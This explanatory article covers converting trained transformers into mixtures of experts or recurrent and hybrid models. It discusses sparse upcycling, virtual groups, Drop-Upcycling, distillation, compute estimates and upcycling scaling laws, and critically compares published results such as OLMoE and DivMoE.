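# Converting trained transformers into new architectures: upcycling and distillation

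## What a trained transformer contains and what can be reused

A transformer is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer et al., 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, and it is now the standard basis of large language models. Training one from scratch takes a lot of computation. According to figures collected in *Sparse Upcycling* (Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp et al., 2022), the number of arithmetic operations rose from about 0.5 sextillion for Google's BERT-Large in 2018 to 2,527 sextillion for Google's PaLM in 2022.

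That money buys a very long list of numbers that fit one architecture, meaning one particular arrangement of layers and operations. A developer who wants a different architecture can start again from random numbers or use conversion, which is any procedure that builds a model of a new architecture from a trained model instead of from random weights. The old model's training is already paid for, so the developer pays only for the change. How much of the old model can be reused depends on what it contains.

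### Tokens, weights and the two halves of a block

Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often with tens of thousands of entries. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's width (512 in the original base model, several thousand in large ones). The vectors pass through a stack of near-identical blocks. Finally, an output head turns the last vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

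The weights, or parameters, are the adjustable numbers in all of these layers, and they start out random. During pre-training, the model predicts the next token at every position in a large body of text. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. The weights come to encode grammar and facts as a by-product of this training.

Each block has two main parts, attention and a feed-forward layer. Each part adds its output to its input vector, and small normalization layers keep the numbers in a workable range.

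Attention moves information between positions. Three learned matrices turn the vector of each token into a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. For the token at position *t*, softmax attention then computes

$$o_t=\sum_{i\le t}\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}\,v_i$$

where *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. The dot product measures how well the current query matches an earlier key. The exponential makes every match positive and exaggerates the strong ones, and the division makes the resulting shares add up to one. The output is therefore a weighted average of the values, dominated by the best-matching tokens. Vaswani and colleagues divided by √*d* because they suspected that large dot products would otherwise leave the softmax with almost no gradient to learn from. A layer runs several such computations side by side, called heads,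 and a fourth matrix merges their outputs.

The sum in the formula runs over every token so far, so the ten-thousandth token needs ten thousand comparisons, and the total number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. Memory use also grows with each token, because the model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them at every step. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, from the Google DeepMind engineering guide *How To Scale Your Model*, gives a typical case in which a model with 64 layers and a width of 8,192, storing one byte per number, needs 8 gibibytes of cache for a single text of 8,192 tokens. Developers often let several heads share keys and values to shrink the cache.

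Attention's compute grows with the square of the text's length, but this matters less than is often assumed, at least in training. By the same guide's arithmetic, comparing tokens with each other takes more compute than the rest of the model only when the text is longer than eight times the model's width, or about 64,000 tokens for a width of 8,000. The cache is the more pressing problem when a model writes long answers or reads long documents.

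The feed-forward layer works on each position separately, so it needs no cache. It expands the vector, usually to about four times the model's width, sets the negative entries to zero (or applies some smoother function) and shrinks the result back. It also holds most of the weights. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a block of the usual proportions 4*w*² attention weights and 8*w*² feed-forward weights, where *w* is the width, so two thirds of the block's weights are in the feed-forward layer. The share is three quarters in an example in the DeepMind guide that uses a newer gated design.

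### Two targets, and what each one keeps

The two main conversions attack different halves of the block.

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture of experts (MoE) splits its feed-forward layers into experts, which are themselves feed-forward networks, and adds a router, a small layer that chooses a few experts for each token. The total number of parameters rises with the number of experts, but the number used for any one token, called the active parameters, stays close to the dense model's total. An MoE can therefore be much larger than a dense model while doing roughly the same amount of arithmetic per token. It doesn't save memory, because all the experts must be loaded and the KV cache is as big as before.

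A recurrent layer replaces attention by compressing the earlier tokens into a state of fixed size. It updates that state once per token, so the ten-thousandth token takes no more time or memory than the tenth. The main kinds are linear attention and state-space models such as Mamba. Recurrent layers save computation only on long texts. In Vaswani and colleagues' comparison, a classical recurrent layer needs more computation than attention whenever the text has fewer tokens than the vectors have dimensions. They also dropped recurrence because it forced training to proceed one position at a time. *Joint Fine-Tuning and Conversion of Pre-Trained Speech and Language Models* (He and Garner, 2025) explains that newer recurrent layers can be trained in parallel because their state update contains no non-linear step. But a fixed-size state still cannot hold an unlimited text exactly, so many developers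 build hybrid models, which keep softmax attention in some layers and use recurrent layers in the rest. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (Raje, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3.5, Kimi K3 and Nemotron 3 Nano among the open-weight hybrids.

| Part of the model | Dense model to mixture of experts | Softmax attention to recurrent or hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, normalization, output head | Carry over | Carry over |
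| Attention | Carries over | Gives way to recurrent layers in most or all blocks; the old query, key and value matrices can serve as starting weights |
| Feed-forward layers | Carry over, with one copy per expert in the converted layers | Carry over |
| New parts | Router | Varies with the layer: a small feature map, or gates and a short convolution |

The first column of changes follows the recipe of Komatsuzaki and colleagues, in which only the router starts from random weights. The second column follows a typical case from Raje and colleagues, who converted two 36-layer models by keeping attention in every fourth layer and using recurrent layers for the other 27.

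Since the feed-forward layers hold two thirds or more of the weights in each block, most of a transformer's weights survive even the more drastic of the two operations. But the share of weights kept overstates how much of the model's ability survives. Pre-training tuned each weight to work with the layers around it, so a new layer in the middle disrupts every layer above it. Raje and colleagues first trained each new layer by itself to reproduce the internal vectors of the original model. After that stage, the assembled model wrote text that was "coherent, albeit inaccurate and unrelated", even though nearly all its weights still came from a capable model. Further training has to make the layers work together again, and that is where the compute for a conversion goes.

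### Counting the cost

A simple rule gives the compute for any such training run:

$$C \approx 6 \times \text{active parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

The rule goes back to Kaplan and colleagues. In the forward pass, each active weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass, which works out how to change the weights, takes twice as many operations, because each matrix needs one product for its weights and another to pass the error back to the layer below. The total is six operations per active weight per token. In a mixture of experts, only the active parameters count, because experts that a token isn't routed to do no arithmetic for it.

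The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, applies the rule to a dense model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

$$6 \times 3.8\cdot10^{9} \times 3.3\cdot10^{12} \approx 7.5\cdot10^{22}\ \text{operations}$$

By comparison, Raje and colleagues used about 3 billion tokens to convert a 4-billion-parameter model. Training the Commission's 3.8-billion-parameter model on the same number of tokens would take about 7 · 10¹⁹ operations, roughly a thousandth of the original run. If a second model of equal size has to check every token, its forward passes add another third, and generating text adds more, but neither changes the order of magnitude much.

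The rule leaves out the computation for comparing tokens in attention, so it holds only when texts are much shorter than twelve times the model's width. For longer texts, the estimate needs an extra term that grows with their length. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of predicting how models scale, includes such a term and keeps the factor of six.

### Copying weights and imitating outputs

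There are two ways to carry what a model has learned into another model. He and Garner call them parameter transfer and behaviour transfer.

The direct way to reuse a trained transformer is to copy its weights. Only the original developer and people who can download the model can do this. The new architecture must also have layers whose shapes match the copied weights.

Distillation trains one model (the student) to reproduce the outputs or internal states of another (the teacher), which doesn't require the two to share parameters. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) argues that equating a model's knowledge with its parameter values makes it hard to see how the model's form could change while its knowledge stays the same. It proposes treating knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs. The useful signal is in all the probabilities the teacher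 assigns, including those for wrong answers. An image classifier may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance of its being a carrot. The student can learn something about how the teacher generalizes from that ratio.

"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" measured how much a student can learn from a teacher's outputs, using handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one, trained normally, made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's softened probabilities, it made 74. In another experiment, the student's training data contained no examples of the digit 3. It still recognized 98.6% of the threes in the test set after one number, its bias against answering "3", was corrected. These were tiny networks with the same general design, and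 the task was easy, so the result is little evidence about transfer between architectures. It does show that a teacher's outputs can convey information missing from the student's own examples.

How much access imitation needs depends on what the student imitates:

- To match the teacher's internal states, a developer must run the teacher and read its layers, which in practice means having the weights.
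- To match its probabilities, the developer needs the teacher's full distribution at each token. On-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token of it, belongs here.
- To train on text that the teacher has written, it is enough to be able to send it prompts.

Most conversions of language models combine these methods. Raje and colleagues copy whatever weights fit, then match internal states, and then match probabilities. Someone outside the company that owns a closed model can usually use only the last of these methods, and has to get the starting weights elsewhere.

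The distinction also matters for regulation. When developers estimate whether a model reaches the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, the European Commission wants them to include the compute used to train any reused weights, but they need not include the compute used to train a distillation teacher. The total for a student that starts from random weights can therefore leave out the teacher's large training run, even though the student's abilities depend on it.

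### From wider networks to new architectures

The reuse of trained networks is older than the transformer. In *Net2Net*, Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015) first tried giving a new network extra layers that learned to predict the hidden layers of a trained one, which would in principle have let any architecture learn from any other. This brought no worthwhile speedup, and they left the general problem to future research. They succeeded with a narrower method, copying weights into a wider or deeper network so that it computed exactly the same function at the start, for instance by duplicating a unit and halving the weights on its outgoing connections. A widened image classifier then reached its final accuracy after about 3 million training batches, compared with about 5 million for a randomly initialized one. By 2018 and 2019, as He and Garner recount, other groups were distilling transformers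 into recurrent networks using the transformers' outputs. Kasai, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuning Pretrained Transformers into RNNs*, returned to copying weights. They replaced the softmax in a trained transformer with a recurrent alternative, which added less than 0.2% to the parameters, and then trained the whole model further. A year later Komatsuzaki and colleagues applied the same approach to mixtures of experts and used the name upcycling for copying trained weights into a larger or sparser model and then continuing to train.

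In Kasai and colleagues' language-modelling test, converting a trained transformer into a recurrent model took 98 GPU hours, against 474 for training the same recurrent model from scratch. The converted model also had a better perplexity, 19.6 against 20.8 (perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better). The original transformer had a perplexity of 18.5, and the converted model matched it only when every fourth layer kept its softmax attention. On translation the saving was smaller, 82 hours against 123. The 98 hours don't include training the original transformer, which Kasai and colleagues took as given.

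Their training text was about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia, tens of thousands of times less than the Commission's example. Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, cost vastly more to train than either, so a developer could save a great deal by not repeating such a run. A new architecture can inherit frontier capability without a full training run only if the extra training stays small relative to the cost of the original run as models grow, and the converted model keeps the abilities that made the original worth converting, including those that perplexity barely reflects.

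## Turning a dense model into a mixture of experts

The sparse upcycling recipe of Komatsuzaki and colleagues has four steps, and nearly all the compute goes into the last one:

1. Pick the blocks to convert and copy the feed-forward layer of each one several times. Each copy is an expert.
2. Copy everything else as it is, including the attention layers and the feed-forward layers of the other blocks.
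3. Add a router with random weights to each converted block.
4. Resume training where the dense model left off.

The router is a single matrix $W_r$ that gives every expert a score for the current token. A softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one across all the experts. The layer then runs only the *k* experts with the largest weights, often two, and adds up their weighted outputs:

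$$y=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top }k} p_i\,E_i(x),\qquad p=\mathrm{softmax}(W_r\,x)$$

Here *x* is the token's vector and $E_i$ is expert number *i*.

### Keeping the output unchanged

Suppose a converted layer has just two experts, both exact copies of the original feed-forward layer *F*, and the random router gives them weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The output is

$$0.7\,F(x)+0.3\,F(x)=F(x)$$

The router's choice makes no difference, so the new model starts out with exactly the old model's behaviour.

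Now suppose there are eight experts, and the two that run have weights of 0.3 and 0.2. The other half of the weight belongs to experts that don't run, so the output is only 0.5 *F*(*x*). In every converted block, the layer adds half as much to the token's vector as the later blocks were trained to receive. An untrained router usually shrinks the output even more, because its weights start out nearly equal and two experts out of eight get only about a quarter of the total.

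One fix is to divide the chosen weights by their sum, which turns 0.3 and 0.2 into 0.6 and 0.4. Applying the softmax only to the scores of the chosen experts has the same effect. In *Upcycling Large Language Models into Mixture of Experts*, a study from the chipmaker NVIDIA, He, Khattar and colleagues (2024) point out two drawbacks. The size of the router's scores no longer carries any information, and if only one expert runs per token, its weight is always 1 and the router can't learn from the prediction error. In their tests, the version without the fix trained better, provided they enlarged the expert weights to make up for the shrinkage. Komatsuzaki and colleagues had earlier found that rescaling the weights to sum to one helped their image models but slightly hurt their language models, which scored 78.8% with rescaling and 79.3% without it on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding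 tasks. Matching the dense model exactly at the start is convenient, but it doesn't determine how good the new model is after long training.

### The first experiments

Komatsuzaki and colleagues tested their recipe on Google's T5 language models and on Vision Transformers, which classify images. In the language models, they converted every other block and gave each converted block 32 experts. T5 Base grew from 248 million parameters to 2 billion, and T5 XL from 2.85 billion to 26.3 billion. For comparison, they kept training the original dense models for the same amount of chip time.

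The converted and dense models performed about equally after a little extra training, but the converted models did better with more. T5 Base and T5 Large beat their dense counterparts by 1.5 to 2 points on SuperGLUE after extra training equal to 55% and 46% of the original run, respectively. One converted image model needed 13% extra training time to gain a percentage point in a test with ten labelled examples per class, compared with 58% for the dense version. However, T5 Base had already reached a plateau when the comparison began, so further dense training was a weak baseline.

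The copied experts clearly helped. When Komatsuzaki and colleagues gave an image model random experts but kept the rest of its trained weights, it took a long time to catch up with a model made by the standard recipe. A language model that started entirely from random weights caught up with its upcycled counterpart only after using about 120% of the dense model's original compute. But it improved faster per step, partly because its experts could develop separately from the beginning.

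### Why copies are slow to specialise

A mixture of experts justifies its extra memory only if the experts learn different things, which is hard when they start as identical copies. As long as the experts are identical and their routing weights sum to one, the output is *F*(*x*) regardless of the router's scores, so the router gets no gradient from the prediction error. The experts do start to diverge, because the randomly initialized router sends them different tokens. But they all start from the same good solution, and small updates leave them close to it.

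He et al. measured this drift on a 2-billion-parameter model using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights point in the same direction. When they continued training at the low learning rate from the end of dense training, the experts' similarity to the original layer stayed close to 1. Raising the learning rate back to its pre-training level lowered the similarity to between 0.6 and 0.7. The model trained at the higher rate got worse at first but then overtook the one trained at the low rate.

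Raising the learning rate helps only up to a point. On a 15-billion-parameter model, 256 experts did slightly worse than 64, and He and colleagues suspect that so many copies are hard to make different from one another. Komatsuzaki and colleagues tried adding random noise to the copies, but a little had almost no effect and a lot made the model worse. Developers also add a small penalty for uneven use of the experts, and He and colleagues found that some experts fell out of use without it. The penalty spreads tokens across the experts but doesn't train any of them to specialize.

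### Slicing one layer into many experts

Many newer mixtures of experts have a large number of narrow experts instead of a few full-width ones. If a developer replaces eight full-width experts with 64 that are an eighth as wide, and runs eight per token instead of one, the amount of arithmetic per token stays the same. But the router can choose among more than four billion combinations of experts instead of eight single experts.

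A feed-forward layer is easy to split because its output is a sum over its hidden units. Each unit computes one number from the input and adds a fixed vector, multiplied by that number, to the output. If a developer divides the units into slices, the outputs of the slices add up to exactly the original layer's output, *F*(*x*).

He et al. first tried the obvious method, cutting each layer into eight slices and copying each slice eight times to make 64 experts. The loss was very high, and training never brought it back to the original level. The method had two faults. The router could pick two copies of one slice and none of another, which left out part of the layer. The output was also far too small, because each expert had a weight of about 1/64.

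Their cure for the missing slices is a way of initialising the router that they call virtual groups. Take two slices, *a* and *b*, with two copies of each. The router starts with the same score for *a*₁ and *b*₁, and another shared score for *a*₂ and *b*₂. If the weights come out as 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, the top two experts are *a*₁ and *b*₁, which make up one complete layer:

$$0.3\,F_a(x)+0.3\,F_b(x)=0.3\,F(x)$$

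The second pair may score higher for a different token, but it is also complete. The pairing holds only at the start, because training can then change each score separately.

The output is still too small, and its approximate size follows from the design. With *G* slices, *c* copies of each and *k* experts per token, every weight is about 1/(*cG*), and the chosen slices together make up *k*/*G* of a full layer. So

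$$y\approx\frac{k}{c\,G^2}\,F(x)$$

When all three numbers are eight, this is 1/64. He et al. compensate by multiplying each expert's two weight matrices by 4, the cube root of 64. They use the cube root because their 15-billion-parameter model squares its hidden values, so scaling both matrices by 4 multiplies the output by 4² × 4 = 64. They also tried factors of 2 and 2.5, but 4 worked best.

He and colleagues then converted Nemotron-4 15B, a dense model that NVIDIA had trained on 8 trillion tokens, and trained the converted model on another trillion. The dense model, after the same extra trillion tokens, scored 65.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. A version with 64 narrow experts scored 66.2%, a gain of 0.9 points for the same amount of arithmetic. A version with eight full-width experts, two of them used per token, scored 67.6%, the figure reported in the abstract,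 but it does about twice as much feed-forward arithmetic per token as the dense model.

Virtual groups and weight scaling are now standard tools, and NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) lists both among the features of the company's open-source training library. According to the same report, counting arithmetic understates the resources needed to train a converted model. The chips must hold gradients and optimizer data for every expert as well as its weights, and in very large models, sending tokens between chips can take up to 60% of training time if engineers don't optimize it.

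### Giving up some of the old weights

Virtual groups protect the dense model's abilities but leave the copies of each slice identical. Nakamura, Akiba and colleagues (2025), in *Drop-Upcycling*, deliberately sacrifice part of what the dense model learned. Their method treats each expert separately:

1. Choose a random share *r* of the expert's hidden units.
2. Measure the mean and spread of the weights attached to those units in each of the layer's matrices.
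3. Replace these weights with random numbers that have the same mean and spread.

The method replaces whole units, including their input and output weights, so the remaining units still work as before. Replacing half of the units in each expert gave the best results. Any two experts then have about a quarter of the original units in common.

Nakamura and colleagues used eight full-width experts, with two active per token, and usually trained the converted models on 500 billion tokens. Models whose experts were plain copies started well but then improved slowly. Drop-Upcycling models improved about as fast as a model trained from scratch and stayed ahead of it. The largest, with 5.9 billion active parameters, matched a 13-billion-parameter dense model of the same family with about a quarter of the training compute.

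He et al. had also re-initialised half of each expert's weights and saw no benefit. They tested this only on the 2-billion-parameter model, in runs of about 110 billion tokens, whereas Nakamura et al. claim an advantage for runs of hundreds of billions of tokens or more. Both results can be right if the benefit takes that long to outweigh the loss of trained weights.

Some developers have far less data than that. In *SPRI*, Shan, Mao and colleagues (2026) converted a speech-recognition model with a 0.6-billion-parameter language decoder and trained it to translate English speech into 15 languages, using about 6,900 hours of recordings. They used singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple patterns ordered from strongest to weakest. The converted layer keeps one complete copy of the original, which runs for every token, and adds eight routed experts, two of which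 run per token. The experts share the original's input matrices, but each expert's output matrix contains only a quarter of the patterns, scaled down to a thousandth of their original size. The layer therefore starts as the old layer plus very small corrections, which differ because they use different parts of the original matrix.

SPRI averaged 22.2 on BLEU, which scores a translation by its overlap with a reference translation. Fine-tuning the dense model without converting it gave 19.7. The older methods did worse than that, with plain copying at 17.2 and Drop-Upcycling at 18.9.

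That last comparison is probably unfair to the older methods. Shan and colleagues gave all of them the same always-running copy of the original layer. With plain copying, the routed experts' weights sum to one, so together they add a second full copy, and by the paper's formulas the layer starts at 2*F*(*x*). The Drop-Upcycling baseline also looks odd. Its experts scored 99.99% on a measure of how much they differ, but the score should have been around 75% if each had kept half its units, so Shan and colleagues may have re-initialised much more than Nakamura and colleagues recommend. The gain over ordinary fine-tuning doesn't depend on these baselines, but it comes from one task and mostly from one small model.

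### Taking experts from several models

Another way to get different experts is to start from models that already differ. *DivMoE* (Lou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes four copies of a dense model and trains each on 10 billion tokens from one field: mathematics, code, academic writing or general web text. It then cuts each specialist's feed-forward layers into two slices, giving eight experts per layer, and averages the attention layers and other shared parts. The router picks the higher-scoring slice from each specialist, then runs the best two of those four. A token in a computer program may therefore use a code slice and a mathematics slice, but never two slices from the same specialist.

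Lou and colleagues compared this method with earlier ones on Alibaba's dense model Qwen3-1.7B. They trained every converted model on 500 billion tokens and averaged its results on 15 benchmarks. One of the methods they tested, Branch-Train-MiX, also combines separately trained specialists but keeps their feed-forward layers whole.

| Model | Experts | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, unchanged | none | 53.0% |
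| Qwen3-1.7B, trained further on the same data | none | 53.4% |
| Mixture of experts trained from scratch | slices | 22.2% |
| Drop-Upcycling | slices | 23.2% |
| Plain copying | full width | 45.7% |
| Drop-Upcycling | full width | 50.2% |
| NVIDIA's method | slices | 51.1% |
| Branch-Train-MiX | full width, specialised | 51.6% |
| DivMoE without its routing rule | slices, specialised | 52.5% |
| DivMoE | slices, specialised | 55.6% |

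Only the full DivMoE beat the dense model it came from. Every other conversion ended up slightly or much worse after 500 billion tokens of training. DivMoE scored 2.2 points higher than the dense model with the same training data, and the routing rule accounted for 3.1 points of its score.

Drop-Upcycling's score fell from 50.2% to 23.2%, which Lou and colleagues attribute to combining narrow slices with a single source model. They argue that slices from one model are too alike for the router to tell apart, so it sends most tokens to a few experts. But NVIDIA's method also takes all its slices from one model, and it scored 51.1%. Plain copying also had uneven routing, with two experts receiving over 60% of tokens in one deep layer, but still reached 45.7%.

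The fault that He and colleagues found in naive slicing fits the numbers better. Suppose a layer has four copies of each of two slices, and an untrained router picks two of these eight experts at random. It gets one of each slice 57% of the time. Otherwise it computes one half of the layer twice and leaves out the other half. Qwen3-1.7B has 28 blocks, so the chance of a token getting a complete layer in all of them is less than one in a million. Drop-Upcycling also replaces half of what is left with random numbers. Such a model keeps very little of the dense model's ability and may be hardly better than one with random weights. Virtual groups prevent this by making sure that the chosen slices form a complete layer at the start.

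Even so, a bad start shouldn't leave a model near the bottom after 500 billion tokens, and some of Lou and colleagues' figures are inconsistent. In their training log, the from-scratch model scores 35.5% after 150 billion tokens, but in the final table it scores 22.2% after 500 billion. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the two collapsed models scored 30.5% and 32.5%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. All the upcycled models in the log also start between 13% and 23%, including NVIDIA's, which should start near the dense model's 53%. Something besides the choice of experts probably went wrong in these runs or in their scoring. The 23.2% is therefore weak evidence that fine-grained Drop-Upcycling fails in general.

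### Marco-MoE

*Marco-MoE* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two multilingual models from Alibaba, both built from one small dense model, Qwen3-0.6B. The team published the weights, training data and recipe.

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Marco-Nano | Marco-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 0.6 billion | 8 billion | 17.3 billion |
| Active parameters | 0.6 billion | 0.6 billion | 0.86 billion |
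| Experts per layer | none | 232 | 256 |
| Experts per token | none | 8 | 8 |
| Hidden units per expert | 3,072 (whole layer) | 384 | 768 |

Jiang and colleagues combined several of the remedies above. They cut each feed-forward layer into eight slices for Nano and four for Mini, enlarged the weights to keep the output at the right size, copied the slices many times and re-initialised part of each copy with Drop-Upcycling. Training went well even though all the slices came from one model, as in Lou and colleagues' failed run. In a test over 100 billion tokens, the upcycled model learned much faster than one with random weights. Weight scaling made training steadier in that test, though the final loss was about the same without it.

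The experts also specialised by language. Jiang and colleagues recorded which experts the router used for each language and found similar patterns for related languages, such as Spanish, French, Portuguese and Italian. Languages with their own script or few close relatives, including Thai and Hebrew, had distinct patterns.

Marco-Mini averaged 63.7% on English benchmarks, slightly above the 63.3% of Qwen3-4B, a dense model with more than four times as many active parameters. On general multilingual benchmarks, Marco-Mini scored 50.9 to Qwen3-4B's 48.3. Qwen3-4B did better on MMLU, on school mathematics and, by a wide margin, on Chinese exam questions.

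The paper gives Marco-Mini's training compute as 1.56 · 10²³ operations, against 8.64 · 10²³ for Qwen3-4B. Most of Marco-Mini's total appears to come from the earlier training of Qwen3-0.6B, the model that Alibaba converted. At six operations per parameter per token, training Marco-Mini's 0.86 billion active parameters on 5.1 trillion tokens takes only 2.6 · 10²² operations. The remaining 1.3 · 10²³ matches the same estimate for training Qwen3-0.6B on 36 trillion tokens, the most that Jiang and colleagues report for the Qwen3 family. The conversion therefore added about a fifth to the compute already used.

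But 5.1 trillion tokens is a full pre-training run, longer than the one in the European Commission's example. Jiang and colleagues didn't train a model from random weights for the same length of time, so their benchmark scores don't show how much of Marco-Mini's performance comes from its starting weights. Some of its ability also came from a larger Qwen model, which had translated or rewritten part of the training text.

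## When upcycling beats training from scratch

Other groups have run the comparison that Marco-MoE lacks, between an upcycled mixture and the same architecture trained from random weights. They disagree partly because they count the dense model's training differently. *Skywork-MoE* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) separates two cases. If the dense model already exists, for instance as a free download, only the training after conversion counts. If the developer has to train the dense model first, both runs count.

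### A scaling law for upcycled models

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the length of its training, with constants fitted to many runs. Liew, Kato and Takase (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, proposed this one for upcycled models of a fixed size:

$$L = A\,D_1^{-\alpha_1}\,D_2^{-\alpha_2+\alpha_3\log D_1}+E$$

- *L* is the loss on unseen text, which is lower when the model gives the correct next token a higher probability.
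- *D*₁ is the number of tokens in the dense model's training, and *D*₂ is the number in the mixture's training after conversion.
- *A* is a constant that sets the overall scale.
- *α*₁ and *α*₂ set how fast the loss falls as *D*₁ and *D*₂ grow.
- *α*₃ sets how strongly the dense training slows down the later training.
- *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited data.

All the constants are positive, and log is the natural logarithm.

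The interaction term, *α*₃ log *D*₁, is the unusual part. For a given dense model, the law is an ordinary power law in *D*₂ with a starting factor of *A D*₁^(−*α*₁) and an exponent of *α*₂ − *α*₃ log *D*₁. Longer dense training shrinks both, so the mixture starts with a lower loss, but each further doubling of its training data removes a smaller share of the remaining loss. Liew and colleagues suggest that copies specialise even more slowly when the original layer was heavily trained.

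The law is based on dense models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters. The main tests of its form used a 0.1-billion-parameter model, five values each of *D*₁ and *D*₂, and mixtures with four or eight experts. Versions without the interaction term fitted worse in every case. Liew and colleagues then fixed the design at eight experts with two active per token, and added a term for model size. In that fit, *α*₁ is 0.043, *α*₂ is 0.085 and *α*₃ is only 0.0008.

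With these constants, doubling *D*₂ removes 4.6% of the data-dependent part of the loss if the dense model was trained on 2 billion tokens, and 4.2% if it was trained on 2 trillion. For a mixture trained from scratch, the figure is almost 11%. So most of the slowness comes from starting with copies, and longer dense training adds fairly little to it.

The law implies that a longer-trained dense model becomes the worse starting point once log *D*₂ exceeds *α*₁/*α*₃. With the constants above, that takes about 10²³ tokens, far beyond any training run, but the separate fit for the 0.1-billion model puts it at roughly 6 billion. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, looked directly for this crossing, where the less trained model becomes the better start. In more than 450 runs, they found that the same formula also describes dense models that are made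 larger or trained further on code or mathematics. But when they doubled a 15-million-parameter model and trained it on up to about 2,000 tokens per parameter, random variation hid any crossing, and a larger model showed none. Heavily pre-trained models improve more slowly, but there is no clear evidence that a developer should prefer a less trained one.

### The threshold

To compare upcycling with training from scratch, Liew and colleagues define a threshold *D*\*. It is the number of tokens at which a mixture trained from scratch has the same loss as an upcycled one that had *D*\* tokens of dense training and then another *D*\* tokens after conversion:

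$$L_{\text{scratch}}(D^*)=L_{\text{upcycled}}(D_1=D^*,\,D_2=D^*)$$

At that point the dense training has gained nothing. With longer runs of equal length, the from-scratch model is better. For a dense model with *n* billion parameters, the solution is approximately

$$D^*\approx 4\,n^{-0.7+0.04\log n}\ \text{billion tokens}$$

For a 1-billion-parameter model, *n* is 1 and *D*\* is 4 billion tokens. For 7 billion parameters,

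$$D^*\approx 4\times 7^{-0.7+0.04\times1.95}=4\times7^{-0.62}\approx 1.2\ \text{billion tokens}$$

Both figures are far smaller than the trillions of tokens used in modern training runs, but the second is an extrapolation to a 7-billion-parameter dense model, more than six times as large as any that Liew and colleagues converted. Their largest mixture has about 7 billion parameters in total, but it came from a 1-billion-parameter dense model. They also used plain copies of full-width layers throughout, so the threshold may not hold for narrow or partly re-initialised experts.

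The threshold also assumes that *D*₁ and *D*₂ are equal, which is rarely true when someone downloads a heavily trained model and continues training it briefly. The table uses the fitted constants to give rough estimates for other cases, starting from a 1-billion-parameter dense model. The mixture does 1.75 times as much arithmetic per token as the dense model, so the third column converts the dense training into an equivalent number of mixture tokens before adding the two stages.

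| Dense training (tokens) | Training after conversion (tokens) | Both stages, in mixture tokens | From-scratch training for the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 billion | 1.6 billion | 1.2 billion |
| 20 billion | 20 billion | 31 billion | 17 billion |
| 2 trillion | 20 billion | 1.16 trillion | 58 billion |
| 2 trillion | 500 billion | 1.64 trillion | 750 billion |

Rounding in the published constants could move the last column by about a third, and the rows with 2 trillion tokens go far beyond the 74 billion on which Liew and colleagues trained their largest dense model. Even so, upcycling an existing dense model can achieve with 20 billion tokens what would take about 58 billion from scratch. If the dense model has to be trained first, upcycling does worse than training from scratch in every row. When Liew and colleagues choose the model size and both training lengths to minimize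 loss for a fixed amount of compute, they also find that without an existing dense model, it is better to train the final architecture directly.

### The OLMoE result

The best-known negative result comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). In *OLMoE*, Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) converted a 1-billion-parameter dense model, already trained on 2 trillion tokens, into a mixture with eight experts, two of them active. They trained it on another 610 billion tokens, and trained an identical mixture from random weights on the same number. The upcycled model led at first, but the from-scratch model caught up after about 500 billion tokens and pulled ahead near 600 billion.

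Here upcycling did worse than training from scratch, even though the comparison didn't count the 2 trillion tokens used to train the dense model. The from-scratch model caught up with the upcycled one using only 25% of the dense model's training budget, whereas Komatsuzaki and colleagues had found that this took about 120%.

The scaling law could explain why the two figures differ. The longer the dense model was trained, the smaller the fraction of that training a from-scratch model needs to catch up. In the table, that fraction falls from about 115% in the first row to 37% in the last row, which is close to the OLMoE setting. Ai2's dense model had also seen 500 times as many tokens as the 4-billion threshold for its size. But the two studies differed in more than the amount of dense training. Komatsuzaki and colleagues used models with a separate encoder and decoder, and routing in which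 experts choose tokens instead of tokens choosing experts.

The law gets the direction right but can't reliably predict when the crossover happens. At 500 billion tokens, it still predicts a loss about 0.03 lower for the upcycled model, and its typical prediction error was 0.015. It fails for much longer runs. Liew and colleagues fitted the upcycled and from-scratch curves separately, and the two level off at different losses, so the law predicts that the from-scratch mixture would never catch up for this dense model. The OLMoE experiment is better evidence than the law at this scale.

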